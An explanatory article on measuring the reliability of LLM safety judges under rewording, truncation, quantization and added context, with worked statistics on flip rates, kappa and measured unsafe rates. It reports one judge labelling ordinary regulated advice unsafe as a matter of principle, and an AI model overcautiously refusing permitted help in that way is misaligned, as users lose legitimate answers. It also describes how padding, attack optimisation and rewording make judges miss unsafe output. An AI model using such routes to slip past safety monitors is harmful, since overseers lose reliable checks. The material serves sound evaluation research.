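# How reliable AI safety judges are when their inputs are compressed, noisy or altered

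## What safety judges read and how their inputs change

A safety judge is a language model that reads another model's output and labels it safe or unsafe. Developers and researchers use this label, called the verdict, to calculate published safety figures and to block responses judged unsafe before they reach the user. They rely on judges because people cannot read everything that a safety evaluation produces. For example, an attack that repeatedly samples answers to the same harmful request may run up to 10,000 trials per request, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges against human labels.

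A trustworthy verdict depends only on what the response contains and what the written safety rules forbid, so it should stay the same when the response changes from prose to bullet points or a rule's wording changes from "must not" to "is prohibited from". Experiments can test whether real judges meet that standard, but understanding those experiments requires knowing what a judge takes in and what it gives back.

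### From prompt to verdict

The basic layout of a safety judge's prompt goes back to Meta's Llama Guard, and later judges have largely kept it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt with four parts: an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of forbidden categories with a plain description of each, the conversation, and the answer format. The list of categories is the judge's policy, also called a rubric. Some judges receive these parts in separate messages. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a setup for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard that puts the policy in a developer message and the request and response together in a user message.

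A policy can take severity into account as well as topic. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) used a policy modelled on those of large AI developers. This policy assigns each text a harm category and a severity, and defines which combinations count as unsafe. For example, a remark that women have historically faced discrimination falls into the category "violence and hate" but counts as safe because it only conveys neutral information.

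Judges also differ in what they read. Some classify only the user's request, while others classify the request and the response together. If the output comes from an agent (a model that acts on its own, such as by running code on a user's computer), the judge reads a transcript of the agent's steps. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied judges that read such transcripts in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*

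Llama Guard's answer begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and in the second case a further line lists the violated categories. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of that first word can serve as a score. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) makes the step explicit. The model answers Yes or No to the question whether a text violates a stated principle, and the score is

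$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where $LL$ is the log-likelihood of the token and $T$ and $\alpha$ are adjustable constants. With $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the setting in the ShieldGemma team's own evaluation, this is the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No. ShieldGemma checks one type of harm at a time, and for an overall verdict the team took the highest score across the types.

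Evaluators turn a judge's score into a verdict by applying a decision threshold, and both the scales and the thresholds differ from judge to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as harmful, while *CourtGuard* counted a response as a successful attack if a judge called JailJudge scored it above 2. The prompts reproduced in *SafePyramid* (2026) include one for a risk score from 0 to 100 and another for only PASS or FAIL. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", which the user can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), in effect choosing between two thresholds.

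### General models and guard models

Any capable language model can act as a judge if its prompt contains a policy and a request for a verdict. Alloula and colleagues report that general models such as GPT are the most common choice in practice. Weng and colleagues tested mainly small, cheap models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2), reasoning that automated pipelines rarely have the time or money for the largest ones.

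Guard models are judges trained specifically for safety classification. Four open guard models appear repeatedly in the literature, and they differ in what they classify as unsafe.

Llama Guard, originally a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, classifies text using the categories in its prompt. ShieldGemma, in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, checks text against one principle at a time. The HarmBench classifier has the narrower job of determining whether a response carries out a specific harmful behaviour. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *HarmBench*. Their criteria count a clear attempt as a success, but not a response that merely discusses the behaviour. A keylogger script (a program that secretly records what someone types) therefore counts even if its code contains errors.

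WildGuard labels harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, separated the last two because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. In their example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. A refusal and a correct answer would both be harmless, so harm labels alone cannot distinguish an overcautious model from a helpful one.

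Newer guard models differ from conventional classifiers mainly in how they get the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a developer's policy along with the content and reasons about how the policy applies. *LPG* (2026) describes the extra work for the judge, which must read a possibly long policy, find the relevant clauses and base its verdict on them.

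That flexibility makes the judge less stable. A policy-reading judge takes the wording, order and length of the rules as input, so changing any of them can change its verdicts, whereas a conventional classifier never reads the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the safety organisation ROOST, therefore covers how to phrase a policy and how long to make it. OpenAI also publishes finished policies as prompts, including a set for teenage users in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). If many developers copy the same text, any quirk in how the judge responds to its phrasing will affect all of their products.

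All of these judges are pointwise, meaning they give each output its own verdict. Pairwise judges, which are common in tests of general answer quality, read two responses and pick the better one. They tend to favour the response in a certain position. They also cannot produce a safety rate by themselves, since the better of two responses may still be unsafe.

### Where the verdicts go, and how they can be wrong

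*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) distinguishes three uses of judges. In benchmarking, a judge labels a model's responses to a fixed set of requests, and the share it labels unsafe is the model's score. In red-teaming, people or programs try to elicit harmful responses, and the judge determines which attempts worked. In live filtering, the judge screens what passes between a deployed model and its users.

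Speed matters in live filtering. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the relevant content to a slower reasoning judge. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. A version of Qwen3Guard classifies a response token by token while the model is still writing it, so most of its verdicts are on unfinished text.

Some red-teaming methods use the judge as part of the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines two of them. One samples many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, and the other uses the judge's verdicts to guide its search for better attack text. Both select for the judge's mistakes, because a harmless response that the judge wrongly rates harmful counts as a success. Mazeika and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and released a separate classifier for use during attacks, so that nobody would optimise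 against the classifier that computes the final score.

The two kinds of mistake are easiest to see in counts. Eiras and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier on 100 responses, half of which human annotators had labelled unsafe. Its reported error rates correspond to this table, in which "unsafe" is the positive class:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: unsafe (50)** | 44 true positives | 6 false negatives |
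| **Humans: safe (50)** | 11 false positives | 39 true negatives |

The false negative rate is the share of truly unsafe items that the judge calls safe, here 6 of 50, or 12%. The false positive rate is the share of truly safe items that it calls unsafe, here 11 of 50, or 22%. Each rate's denominator is its own row total, so neither rate depends on how many unsafe items the dataset contains.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts to elicit harm that the judge counts as successes. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a harmful behaviour $y$ and $N$ attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, as

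$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the target model's response, up to $T$ tokens long, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no human label. If each response in the table came from one attack attempt, the formula would give a success rate of 55%, compared with 50% based on the human labels.

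Early red-teaming papers gave the judge $c$ different inputs. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine evaluation setups. Some gave GPT-4 the response and a description of the harmful behaviour, some added the attack prompt, and others included the attack prompt but not the description. Two papers could therefore report different success rates for identical responses.

### What can change in the input

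A perturbation is any accidental or deliberate change to what the judge reads. It helps to sort them by the part of the input they alter.

The most familiar changes are to the response itself, which can be reworded, reformatted or translated while its content stays the same. Eiras and colleagues used a language model to rewrite responses as bullet points, news copy and stories, then had people relabel the new versions to confirm that their harmfulness had not changed.

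The text a judge reads can also change in length without being reworded. An attacker may pad a harmful answer with a long harmless one, or an evaluator may cap how much the target model writes. Mazeika and colleagues fixed this cap at 512 tokens after finding that it alone could change attack success rates by up to 30% under the crude string-matching judges of the time.

The policy can change while the response stays fixed. Weng and colleagues rewrote policies by restructuring sentences, swapping in synonyms and moving exceptions to the front. In a separate condition, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

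Judges may also read context beyond the response and the policy. This context may be irrelevant, like the version tags and audit timestamps that Weng and colleagues appended, or informative, like the explanations of recent slang that Alloula and colleagues supplied. It may also be an argument against the judge's verdict. Most judges today give only one verdict, but *Jagged Judges* (2026) raises the prospect of automated moderation appeals, in which an affected person, or a model acting for them, supplies a counterargument and the judge reconsiders.

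Finally, the response may come from a different model than the one the judge was tested on. Models have recognisable styles, and a judge that agreed with human labels on one model's output may do worse on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this model shift. It treats this separately from the distortions that attacks leave in a response and from differences in difficulty between topics. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. Reasoning models' output can also include pages of intermediate thinking, and the Qwen Team collected such text specially when training Qwen3Guard.

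### Three meanings of "compressed"

The word "compressed" turns up in this field for three situations that have little in common.

Compression can mean shortening the text. To save money, a pipeline may cut a long transcript at a fixed length or replace it with a summary, so the judge reads less than the model produced.

Compression can refer to the model that wrote the response. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, to save memory. A quantized model may write different responses from the original, so the judge's input changes even though nobody has edited it. If the judge then marks a larger share of responses unsafe, its verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether the quantized model behaves worse or the judge handles that model's writing style badly.

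Compression can also refer to the judge. A quantized judge reads the same input as before, so the test is of the judge itself. A judge's precision can also change without a planned experiment. *CourtGuard* describes running a guard model at 16-bit precision on a graphics processor where one was available, and at 32-bit on an ordinary processor otherwise.

### When a verdict should hold and when it should move

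A label-preserving perturbation leaves the correct verdict unchanged, while a label-changing perturbation alters it for some items. A good judge's verdict should change exactly when the correct verdict does. Alloula and colleagues write the correct label as $\mu_s(z)$, which depends only on the text's harm category and severity, $z$, and the policy, $s$. Paraphrasing the response changes neither $z$ nor $s$. Switching to a more lenient policy changes $s$, so some verdicts should go from unsafe to safe.

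Testing only for stability would reward a judge that ignored its policy completely. Weng and colleagues point out that such a judge would pass every test that only rewords the policy. They therefore also run the strict-to-lenient switch on the same judge and check that its verdicts move in the expected direction. Inan and colleagues had already included both kinds of policy change, those that should alter the verdict and those that should not, in Llama Guard's training data. In some examples they deleted categories that the conversation did not violate and kept the label, and in others they deleted every violated category and changed the label to safe.

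The class a change belongs to is not always obvious. Moving an exception to the top of a policy is harmless if order carries no priority, but rewriting the policy so that "safe" comes first can alter the default for borderline cases, so Weng and colleagues put the two edits in different classes. Translating a response can stop it from counting as harmful even if it preserves the meaning, because the HarmBench criteria require a response to be in English or otherwise easy for English speakers to recognise as harmful. Truncation is riskier still, because some responses open with a refusal and then comply. Cutting such a response after its first paragraph turns an unsafe item into a safe one.

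A changed verdict may correct an earlier mistake, even where the correct label stays the same. Alloula and colleagues give the example of a judge applying a policy that forbids talk of alcohol to text containing the invented slang word "alky". A note explaining the word doesn't change the correct label, but it may help the judge reach it. The flip rate, the share of items whose verdict differs between two conditions, counts corrections and new mistakes alike, so Alloula and colleagues also scored the verdicts against human labels in each condition.

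## Measuring agreement between verdicts before and after a change

To measure how a change affects a judge, an experimenter runs the judge twice on the same responses, first with the original input and then with the altered one. Each response gets a pair of verdicts, and the usual statistics are all calculated from counts of these pairs.

### The paired table

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 responses and calls 100 of them unsafe. The experimenter rewords the responses without changing their meaning and runs the judge again. This time the judge calls 40 of those 100 safe, and it calls 10 responses unsafe that it had previously called safe.

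| | After: unsafe | After: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: unsafe** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Before: safe** | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The table contains no human labels. It compares the judge only with itself.

Fifty of the 1,000 verdicts changed, so the flip rate is 5% and the raw agreement is 95%. But 40% of the responses first called unsafe changed verdict, compared with about 1% of those first called safe. If this judge were filtering a chatbot's output, it would now let through two in five of the responses it used to block. An overall flip rate hides this difference when unsafe verdicts are rare, so it helps to report the flip rate separately for each starting verdict.

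Direction matters too. Write $n_{US}$ for the number of verdicts that go from unsafe to safe, $n_{SU}$ for the number that go the other way, and $n$ for the number of responses. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{US} + n_{SU}}{n}, \qquad \text{change in unsafe rate} = \frac{n_{SU} - n_{US}}{n}$$

Every flip adds to the flip rate, but flips in opposite directions cancel in the unsafe rate, which here falls by 3 percentage points, from 10% to 7%. The unsafe rate cannot change by more than the flip rate, so with a flip rate of 5%, the published figure changes by at most 5 points.

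Suppose instead that 25 verdicts flip each way. Agreement is still 95%, but the unsafe rate stays at 10%. A quarter of the responses first called unsafe now pass, yet someone who compared only the two published rates would conclude that rewording had no effect.

### McNemar's test for a shift in the unsafe rate

McNemar's test checks whether an imbalance between the two kinds of flip could be luck. If the change had no effect on the overall unsafe rate, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test ignores the 950 responses whose verdicts stayed the same and uses only the 50 that changed:

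$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{US} - n_{SU})^2}{n_{US} + n_{SU}} = \frac{(40-10)^2}{50} = 18$$

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 18 about once in 45,000 experiments. With 25 flips each way, it is zero. Using the pairs makes the test much more sensitive. A standard test that treated the two runs as separate samples of 1,000 responses would give a statistic of about 5.8 for the same drop from 10% to 7%.

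A large value is evidence that the rate moved, but it doesn't measure how far. Forty flips one way and ten the other give a value of 18 whether the dataset has 1,000 responses or 100,000, but in the larger dataset they move the unsafe rate by only 0.03 points. Reports should therefore give the size of the shift alongside the test result. In the 1,000-response example, the unsafe rate falls by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.6 to 4.4.

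When few verdicts change, the chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable. An exact version of the test calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The mid-p version does the same but counts only half the probability of the observed split. If 8 verdicts change one way and 2 the other, the exact p-value is 0.109 and the mid-p value is 0.065. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions of the test for false alarms and power in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They concluded that this exact version is too conservative and that the mid-p and ordinary chi-squared versions are both better. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, switches to mid-p when fewer than 20 items change.

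This test needs no separate correction for random variation between runs, because two single runs on identical input are equally likely to differ in either direction. But it does need a correction when the same item is used repeatedly. Ten paraphrases of one response are not ten independent pieces of evidence, since the verdict on a response near the judge's threshold may flip under most of them. Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy several ways for each transcript and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole transcripts, each with all its comparisons.

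### Cohen's kappa

Two sets of verdicts can agree often just because most verdicts in both are "safe". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement relative to the level expected by chance.

Let $p$ be the unsafe rate before the change and $q$ the rate after it. If someone shuffled the second set of verdicts at random among the responses, the share of matches would on average be

$$P_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

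In the example this is $0.10 \times 0.07 + 0.90 \times 0.93 = 0.844$. Random verdicts with the right totals would already agree 84.4% of the time. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The observed agreement $P_o$ is one minus the flip rate $F$. Substituting that gives a form that is easier to interpret:

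$$\kappa = \frac{(1 - F) - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{(1 - P_e) - F}{1 - P_e} = 1 - \frac{F}{1 - P_e}$$

The denominator is the flip rate that shuffling would produce. In the example, shuffling would change 156 verdicts and the rewording changed 50, so kappa is $1 - 50/156$, or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means no flips, 0 means as many flips as shuffling would cause, and a negative value means more.

The three scenarios below all have 95% agreement. In the last one the judge calls half of the responses unsafe.

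| Statistic | Question it answers | 100 unsafe at first; 40 turn safe, 10 turn unsafe | 100 unsafe at first; 25 flips each way | 500 unsafe at first; 25 flips each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | How many verdicts changed? | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Unsafe rate | Did the published figure move? | 10% → 7% | 10% → 10% | 50% → 50% |
| McNemar's statistic | Could the shift be chance? | 18 | 0 | 0 |
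| Cohen's kappa | How do the flips compare with chance? | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The gap between 0.68 and 0.72 comes from the slightly lower share of unsafe verdicts in the first scenario, not from a penalty for one-sided flips. If both runs had called 85 responses unsafe, with 25 flips each way, kappa would also be 0.68. Kappa is therefore a poor way to detect a systematic drift towards "safe", which is often the most important failure in a safety evaluation.

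### Why kappa collapses when one label dominates

Kappa rises from 0.72 to 0.90 in the table even though the number of flips is the same. Randomly shuffling the verdicts would change 500 of them on average when the judge calls half of the 1,000 responses unsafe, but only 180 when it calls a tenth unsafe, so the same 50 flips lower kappa more in the second case. If only 25 of the 1,000 verdicts were unsafe, all 25 could turn safe while 25 others turned unsafe. Agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would be about −0.03, because the two runs would share no unsafe verdicts.

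Statisticians knew long before language models that kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the ratings are the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners each rated 60 eyes "yes" or "no". They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those shared ratings were "yes" and one was "no". When the data were rebalanced to 27 shared "yes" ratings and 26 shared "no" ratings, agreement was still 88% but kappa rose to 0.77.

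Red-teaming can produce very lopsided labels. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) deliberately used a weak target model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and had three larger models vote on whether each of its answers failed the task. The tasks tested reasoning, instruction-following and tool use, so the votes concern competence rather than harmfulness, but agreement is calculated the same way. Almost every vote was "fail". Llama 3.3 70B passed one answer and GPT-OSS 120B passed three. These two judges agreed 87% of the time, slightly below the 87.3% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.053.

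Khandelwal reports 45 votes per judge, but the agreement figures fit 30. With 30 votes, 26 matches give 87% agreement, and one pass from one judge and three from the other give the reported pass rates of 3% and 10%. With the same numbers of passes among 45 votes, the judges could disagree on at most four answers, so agreement would be at least 91% and kappa no lower than about −0.03. The figures probably come from the study's initial pilot, which had 30 prompts.

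With so few passes, moving just one can change kappa greatly. If Llama's one pass had gone to an answer that GPT-OSS also passed, agreement would have risen to 93%, and kappa would have risen from below chance level to 0.47, which many researchers would call moderate agreement.

Khandelwal attributes the near-zero kappa to skewed labels and recommends reporting disagreement by task type. The three judges disagreed on none of the reasoning prompts, 13% of the tool-use prompts and 33% of the instruction-following prompts. That breakdown is more useful than a single kappa, but the low kappa is still informative. The pairwise figures imply that no two judges ever passed the same answer, so the 87% agreement consists entirely of shared "fail" votes and is no evidence that the judges can agree on which answers are acceptable.

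Some statisticians prefer measures that depend less on how common each label is. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa fixes chance agreement at one half, which gives $1 - 2F$, or 0.90 in every column of the table above, so it adds nothing to the flip rate. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average unsafe rate across the two sets. It gives about 0.94, 0.94 and 0.90 for the three scenarios. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that, for pairs of equally accurate raters, kappa becomes misleading once one label exceeds about 60% of cases, while AC1 stays close to the observed agreement.

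That steadiness is a drawback in safety work. A judge that misses most of the rare unsafe responses after a rewording can still get a high AC1, because its verdicts on the many safe ones still match. Reporting the four counts in the paired table avoids the choice between measures, since a reader can calculate any of them from the counts but can't recover the counts from kappa alone.

### Several judges or several versions

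Kappa compares two sets of verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number, and it tolerates gaps, which is useful when a judge sometimes returns an answer that a program can't parse. It has the same structure as the second form of kappa:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is the share of judge pairs that disagree on a response, averaged over all responses. If three judges read a response and one dissents, two of the three pairs disagree. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool differ. For the first paired table, alpha is about 0.68, practically the same as kappa.

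Kappa and alpha differ when one judge is stricter than the other. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each judge's own rate of unsafe verdicts, while alpha pools all the verdicts, so a difference in the judges' overall rates also lowers alpha. If one judge calls everything safe and another calls everything unsafe, kappa is 0 and alpha is close to −1.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used alpha to compare six general-purpose models as judges. On English answers to requests such as financial advice, the judges' raw agreement on safety was about 74% but alpha was −0.04. One of the six, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. We would expect a negative alpha from a panel with a consistent outlier. If five judges rated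 every answer safe and the sixth rated every answer unsafe, two thirds of the pairs would agree and alpha would be about −0.2. The low alpha in the study therefore reflects a real difference in standards as well as skewed labels. On answers to requests about violence and similar harms, agreement was 92% and alpha was 0.60.

Alpha can also measure how consistently one judge rates several versions of the same text, by treating its verdicts on each version as if they came from a separate judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did this for English answers and their translations into five other languages. On the safety of regulated advice, Command A had a raw agreement of 98.7% but an alpha of only 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower raw agreement, 80%, but a much higher alpha, 0.58.

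Those figures imply that the rarer label made up less than 1% of Command A's verdicts and roughly 40% of Haiku's. Which judge is more stable depends on the purpose. Translation could barely change the overall safety rate Command A reported, because that judge put nearly every answer in one category. But the few answers it singled out were mostly different in each language, so it would be a bad tool for finding specific problem answers. Haiku changed far more verdicts but still picked out many of the same answers.

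### Subtracting the judge's own noise

Some verdicts would change even if the input stayed the same. Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from word choice. A raw flip rate counts these changes too, so it overstates the effect of a perturbation.

Weng and colleagues correct for it with the excess flip rate. For a change $T$ it is

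$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

where $P_{\text{flip}}(T)$ is the flip rate under the change and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the baseline flip rate. To estimate the baseline they ran each original prompt three times and compared the three possible pairs of runs. An item with two unsafe verdicts and one safe verdict has two mismatched pairs out of three, so it contributes 67%, while an item with three identical verdicts contributes nothing.

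Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate works only if both compare the same kind of verdict. The baseline compares two single runs, and the paper's proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that flips are counted the same way. But Weng and colleagues also give each item an "anchor verdict", the majority of its three original runs, and elsewhere in the paper they define a flip as a departure from that anchor. A majority of three varies less than a single run. For example, if a judge calls an item unsafe 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three only about 12% of the time. If the experimenters counted flips against the majority, a change with no effect would appear to make this item about 6 points more stable.

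A follow-up check suggests that Weng and colleagues did count flips this way. They compared results using three runs per item on the original policy with results using six. For GPT-5.4-mini, the baseline was 6.5% in both conditions, but the excess flip rate for one type of rewrite fell from 2.3% to 0.7%. Extra runs on the original policy can change an item's majority verdict, but they shouldn't systematically change how often one run differs from another. The drop could also be sampling variation between the two conditions, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

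The difference could be large enough to affect rankings. The correct baseline for a comparison with a majority of three lies between half and all of the single-run baseline, depending on how the noise is spread across items. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini had a baseline of 6.8% and an excess flip rate of 1.1%. If its flips were counted against the majority, a matched baseline would put the excess between 1.1% and 4.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an excess of 3.6%, but its baseline was only 0.7%, so the same correction would barely change its excess. GPT-5.4-mini's apparent advantage might then be partly an artefact of the baseline. Comparing the verdict on the altered input with each original run separately, then averaging, would remove the problem without requiring more runs.

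Even a correctly matched excess flip rate has a blind spot. Suppose the judge calls an item unsafe with probability $p$ on the original input and $q$ on the altered one. Two independent single runs, one on each input, differ with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, while two runs on the original input differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = (q - p)(1 - 2p)$$

If a rewrite moves an item's chance of an unsafe verdict from 90% to 10%, the excess flip rate is 0.64, as one would hope. If the chance moves from 50% to 90%, the excess is zero, although an evenly split verdict has become fairly firm. A move from 60% to 90% gives an excess of −0.06. A perturbation that pushes borderline items further the way they already leaned can therefore have a strong effect and a negative excess flip rate.

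Weng and colleagues report some negative values, including −0.8% for the larger GPT-5.6-sol. Sampling error, a mismatched baseline or this sharpening of borderline verdicts could produce them. The change in the unsafe rate distinguishes sharpening from the other two explanations, because sharpening in one direction shifts that rate and noise alone does not.

### Harmful and corrective flips

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) calls a flip positive if a wrong verdict becomes right and negative if a right verdict becomes wrong. If there are only two possible verdicts and the correct label stays the same, every flip is either positive or negative.

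The paired table can't distinguish them, so suppose human annotators check the 50 responses whose verdicts changed in the first scenario and find the following:

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe → safe (40)** | 30 new misses | 10 corrected false alarms |
| **Judge: safe → unsafe (10)** | 6 corrected misses | 4 new false alarms |

With 34 harmful flips and 16 corrective ones, the judge makes 18 more mistakes than before, and its accuracy falls by 1.8 percentage points. It misses 24 more unsafe responses and raises 6 fewer false alarms. But the same 40 flips to "safe" and 10 to "unsafe" could all have been corrections, raising accuracy by 5 points, or all new mistakes, lowering it by 5.

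She et al. added harmless retrieved documents to the inputs of guard models and two general models, then measured how many flips were negative, meaning that a correct verdict became wrong. When the judges classified users' requests, 72% of flips were negative on average. The correct label was known because every request in that test was harmful by design. When the judges classified responses, no such labels existed, so the researchers labelled a sample of 150 flips by hand, 30 for each judge. Of these, 64% were negative and the rest were improvements.

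An accurate judge has far more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix, so most of its flips can be negative even when a perturbation is no more likely to flip correct verdicts than wrong ones. If a judge is right on 90% of items and its verdicts flip at random, about 90% of the flips will be negative. The net change in errors is a better measure of harm than the share of negative flips, because it subtracts corrections from new mistakes and reflects how many verdicts flipped.

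### Stability and correctness

Flips do reveal something about correctness even without labels. When a perturbation preserves the correct label, each flipped item has exactly one wrong verdict, either before or after the change. An item that doesn't flip is right both times or wrong both times. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the judge's error rates before and after, $F$ is the flip rate and $w$ is the share of items it gets wrong both times, then

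$$e_1 + e_2 = F + 2w$$

A flip rate of 5% therefore means the judge's average error rate across the two runs is at least 2.5%. A low flip rate doesn't mean the error rate is low, because $w$ can still be large.

The extreme case is a judge that always says "safe". It never flips, so its flip rate and excess flip rate are both zero. If 10% of the responses are unsafe, it is 90% accurate but misses every unsafe response. Its AC1 is 1, the maximum, while kappa, alpha and McNemar's statistic are undefined because each formula reduces to zero divided by zero.

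Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a less extreme case. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the safety of regulated advice agreed 100% of the time across all six languages, but alpha was undefined because the model gave every answer the same label. The study had no human labels, so we can't tell whether that label was right. The model did use both labels on answers about violence and similar harms, where its agreement across languages was 85% and its alpha was 0.50.

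## How judge errors and thresholds shift a reported safety rate

Developers usually publish one figure, the share of responses that a judge called unsafe. How far this figure is from the true share depends on the judge's two error rates and on how many responses really are unsafe. If a change to the input alters the error rates, the published figure changes even though the tested model behaves the same.

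### From the true rate to the measured rate

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 200 are truly unsafe. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it catches 180 of the 200, and a specificity of 0.95, so it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 safe ones. It reports 220 unsafe responses, a measured rate of 22% against a true rate of 20%. With $\pi$ for the true rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity, the measured rate is

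$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi) = (1-c) + (s+c-1)\,\pi$$

The second form is a straight line in $\pi$. Its slope, $s+c-1$, is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Here J is 0.85, and the line rises from 5% for a perfectly safe model to 90% for one that is always unsafe.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below $(1-c)/(2-s-c)$, which is one third for this judge, and too low when it is above. A model with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 5.9%, most of it false alarms, so the raw figure is least informative about the safest models.

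Real error rates can be much worse. The group of judges behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. The developers tuned the judges to miss few hazardous responses, which tends to raise false alarms. At these error rates, a system that never gave a hazardous response would have a reported hazard rate of about 38%, and one with a true rate of 20% would have a reported rate of about 47%. The developers warn against reading the absolute rates as precise estimates and instead grade each system against a fixed reference system.

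### Comparing two conditions

Grading against a reference works if the judge makes the same errors on both systems. To see why, write the measured rate once for each condition, with subscript 1 for the original and 2 for the altered one, and subtract. Adding and subtracting the rate that the original judge would have reported at the new true rate splits the result into three terms:

$$m_2 - m_1 = (s_1 + c_1 - 1)(\pi_2 - \pi_1) + (s_2 - s_1)\,\pi_2 - (c_2 - c_1)(1 - \pi_2)$$

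*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) derives this equation to separate real effects of quantization from errors of the measuring instrument.

If the judge's error rates stay constant, the last two terms are zero and the measured change is the true change multiplied by J. A real rise from 20% to 30% then appears as a rise from 22% to 30.5%. With the MLCommons error rates, where J is about 0.46, the same 10-point rise would appear as a rise of about 4.6 points. Constant error rates can therefore make a real change look much smaller, but they can't reverse its direction unless the judge does worse than chance.

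Suppose somebody rewords the responses without changing their meaning, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.66 while its specificity stays at 0.95. The true rate is still 20%. The judge now catches 132 of the 200 unsafe responses and still flags 40 safe ones, so the measured rate falls from 22% to 17.2%. The model looks 4.8 points safer only because the judge became less sensitive. If the true rate had also risen to 24%, the measured rate would be 19.6%, so a real rise of 4 points would appear as a fall of 2.4 points.

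The equation weights sensitivity by the share of unsafe responses and specificity by the share of safe ones. At a true rate of 20%, losing 6 points of specificity raises the measured rate by as much as losing 24 points of sensitivity lowers it. With both losses, the measured rate would again be 22%, but the judge would miss a third of the unsafe responses. An unchanged measured rate is therefore weak evidence that the judge is still as accurate as before.

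The same arithmetic applies when the two conditions are different models or different attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparing unlike quantities or on low-validity measurements. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that a judge whose error rates differ between two attacks can rank them in the wrong order.

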